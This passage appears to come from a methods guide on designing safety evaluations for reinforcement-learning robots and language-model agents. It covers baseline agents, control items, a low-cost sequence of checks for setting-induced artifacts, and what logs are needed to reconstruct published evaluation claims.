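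Patterson and colleagues recommend adding an agent that acts at random and, where possible, an "oracle" with information the tested methods lack. In a safety test, the random agent helps show how dangerous the environment is under each setting. For example, if the random agent's cost per 1,000 steps is much lower in 500-step episodes than in longer ones, the short episodes may end before robots reach the hazards.

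Items with no safety content help show whether a setting affects safety in particular or performance in general. Gringras reused the mistakenly registered factual questions for this purpose and collected 12,000 answers. None of the six models did significantly worse on them in any of the three harnesses, so the harnesses didn't damage every kind of answer.

Under map-reduce, the overall factual score fell by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and Opus improved by 10.8 points. The same fault may also affect the control task and the safety task differently, so a steady control score doesn't rule out a common cause. For a robot, the closest equivalent to the control task is the same task in an arena without hazards. If return also collapses there when frame skip changes, the robot has a general control problem.

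### A cheaper order of checks

Most researchers can't afford 80 training runs, let alone 400. They can start with the checks that need no training and stop when they find a problem or run out of money.

1. **Rescore the saved runs under other cost rules.** In the worked example's last row, suppose A's 31 unsafe steps fall within 9 decisions and B's 23 are spread over 14. If the software counted once per decision, A would look safer. The experimenter can also cut 1,000-step records off at step 500 to see what a shorter test would have reported.
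2. **Read some runs and add the trivial agents.** Comparing raw records with their scores can reveal bugs that no statistical method will find. An inactive agent and a random one need no training and can run under all four combinations of settings.
3. **Test the trained agents under new settings.** An agent trained at a frame skip of 1 can run at 4. This shows how it copes with an unexpected change, but not how it would behave if it had trained at 4 and learned to compensate.
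4. **Retrain both methods with all the suspect settings changed together.** In the worked example, comparing only the first and last rows takes 40 runs and finds the reversal, while changing one setting at a time takes 60 and misses it.
5. **Fill in the remaining combinations, then retune.** The extra rows show which settings are responsible, and retuning shows whether new hyperparameters solve the problem.

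Changing all the settings at once can also hide the effects of individual settings. If a higher frame skip favours A and longer episodes favour B, the two effects can cancel out, and the comparison looks stable even though each setting matters.

Rescoring is possible only if someone saved enough detail. Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a community collection built on the Inspect framework. For 110 of them, the necessary evidence was missing or they couldn't link it to the claim. Rerunning an evaluation doesn't recover the missing evidence, because it produces new data and the model or judge may have changed. For a robot, a sufficient log would contain the cost of every simulator step, the type of hazard, the decision the step belonged to and why the episode ended. For a language-model agent, it would contain every message and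 tool call, along with the judge's verdict on each case.
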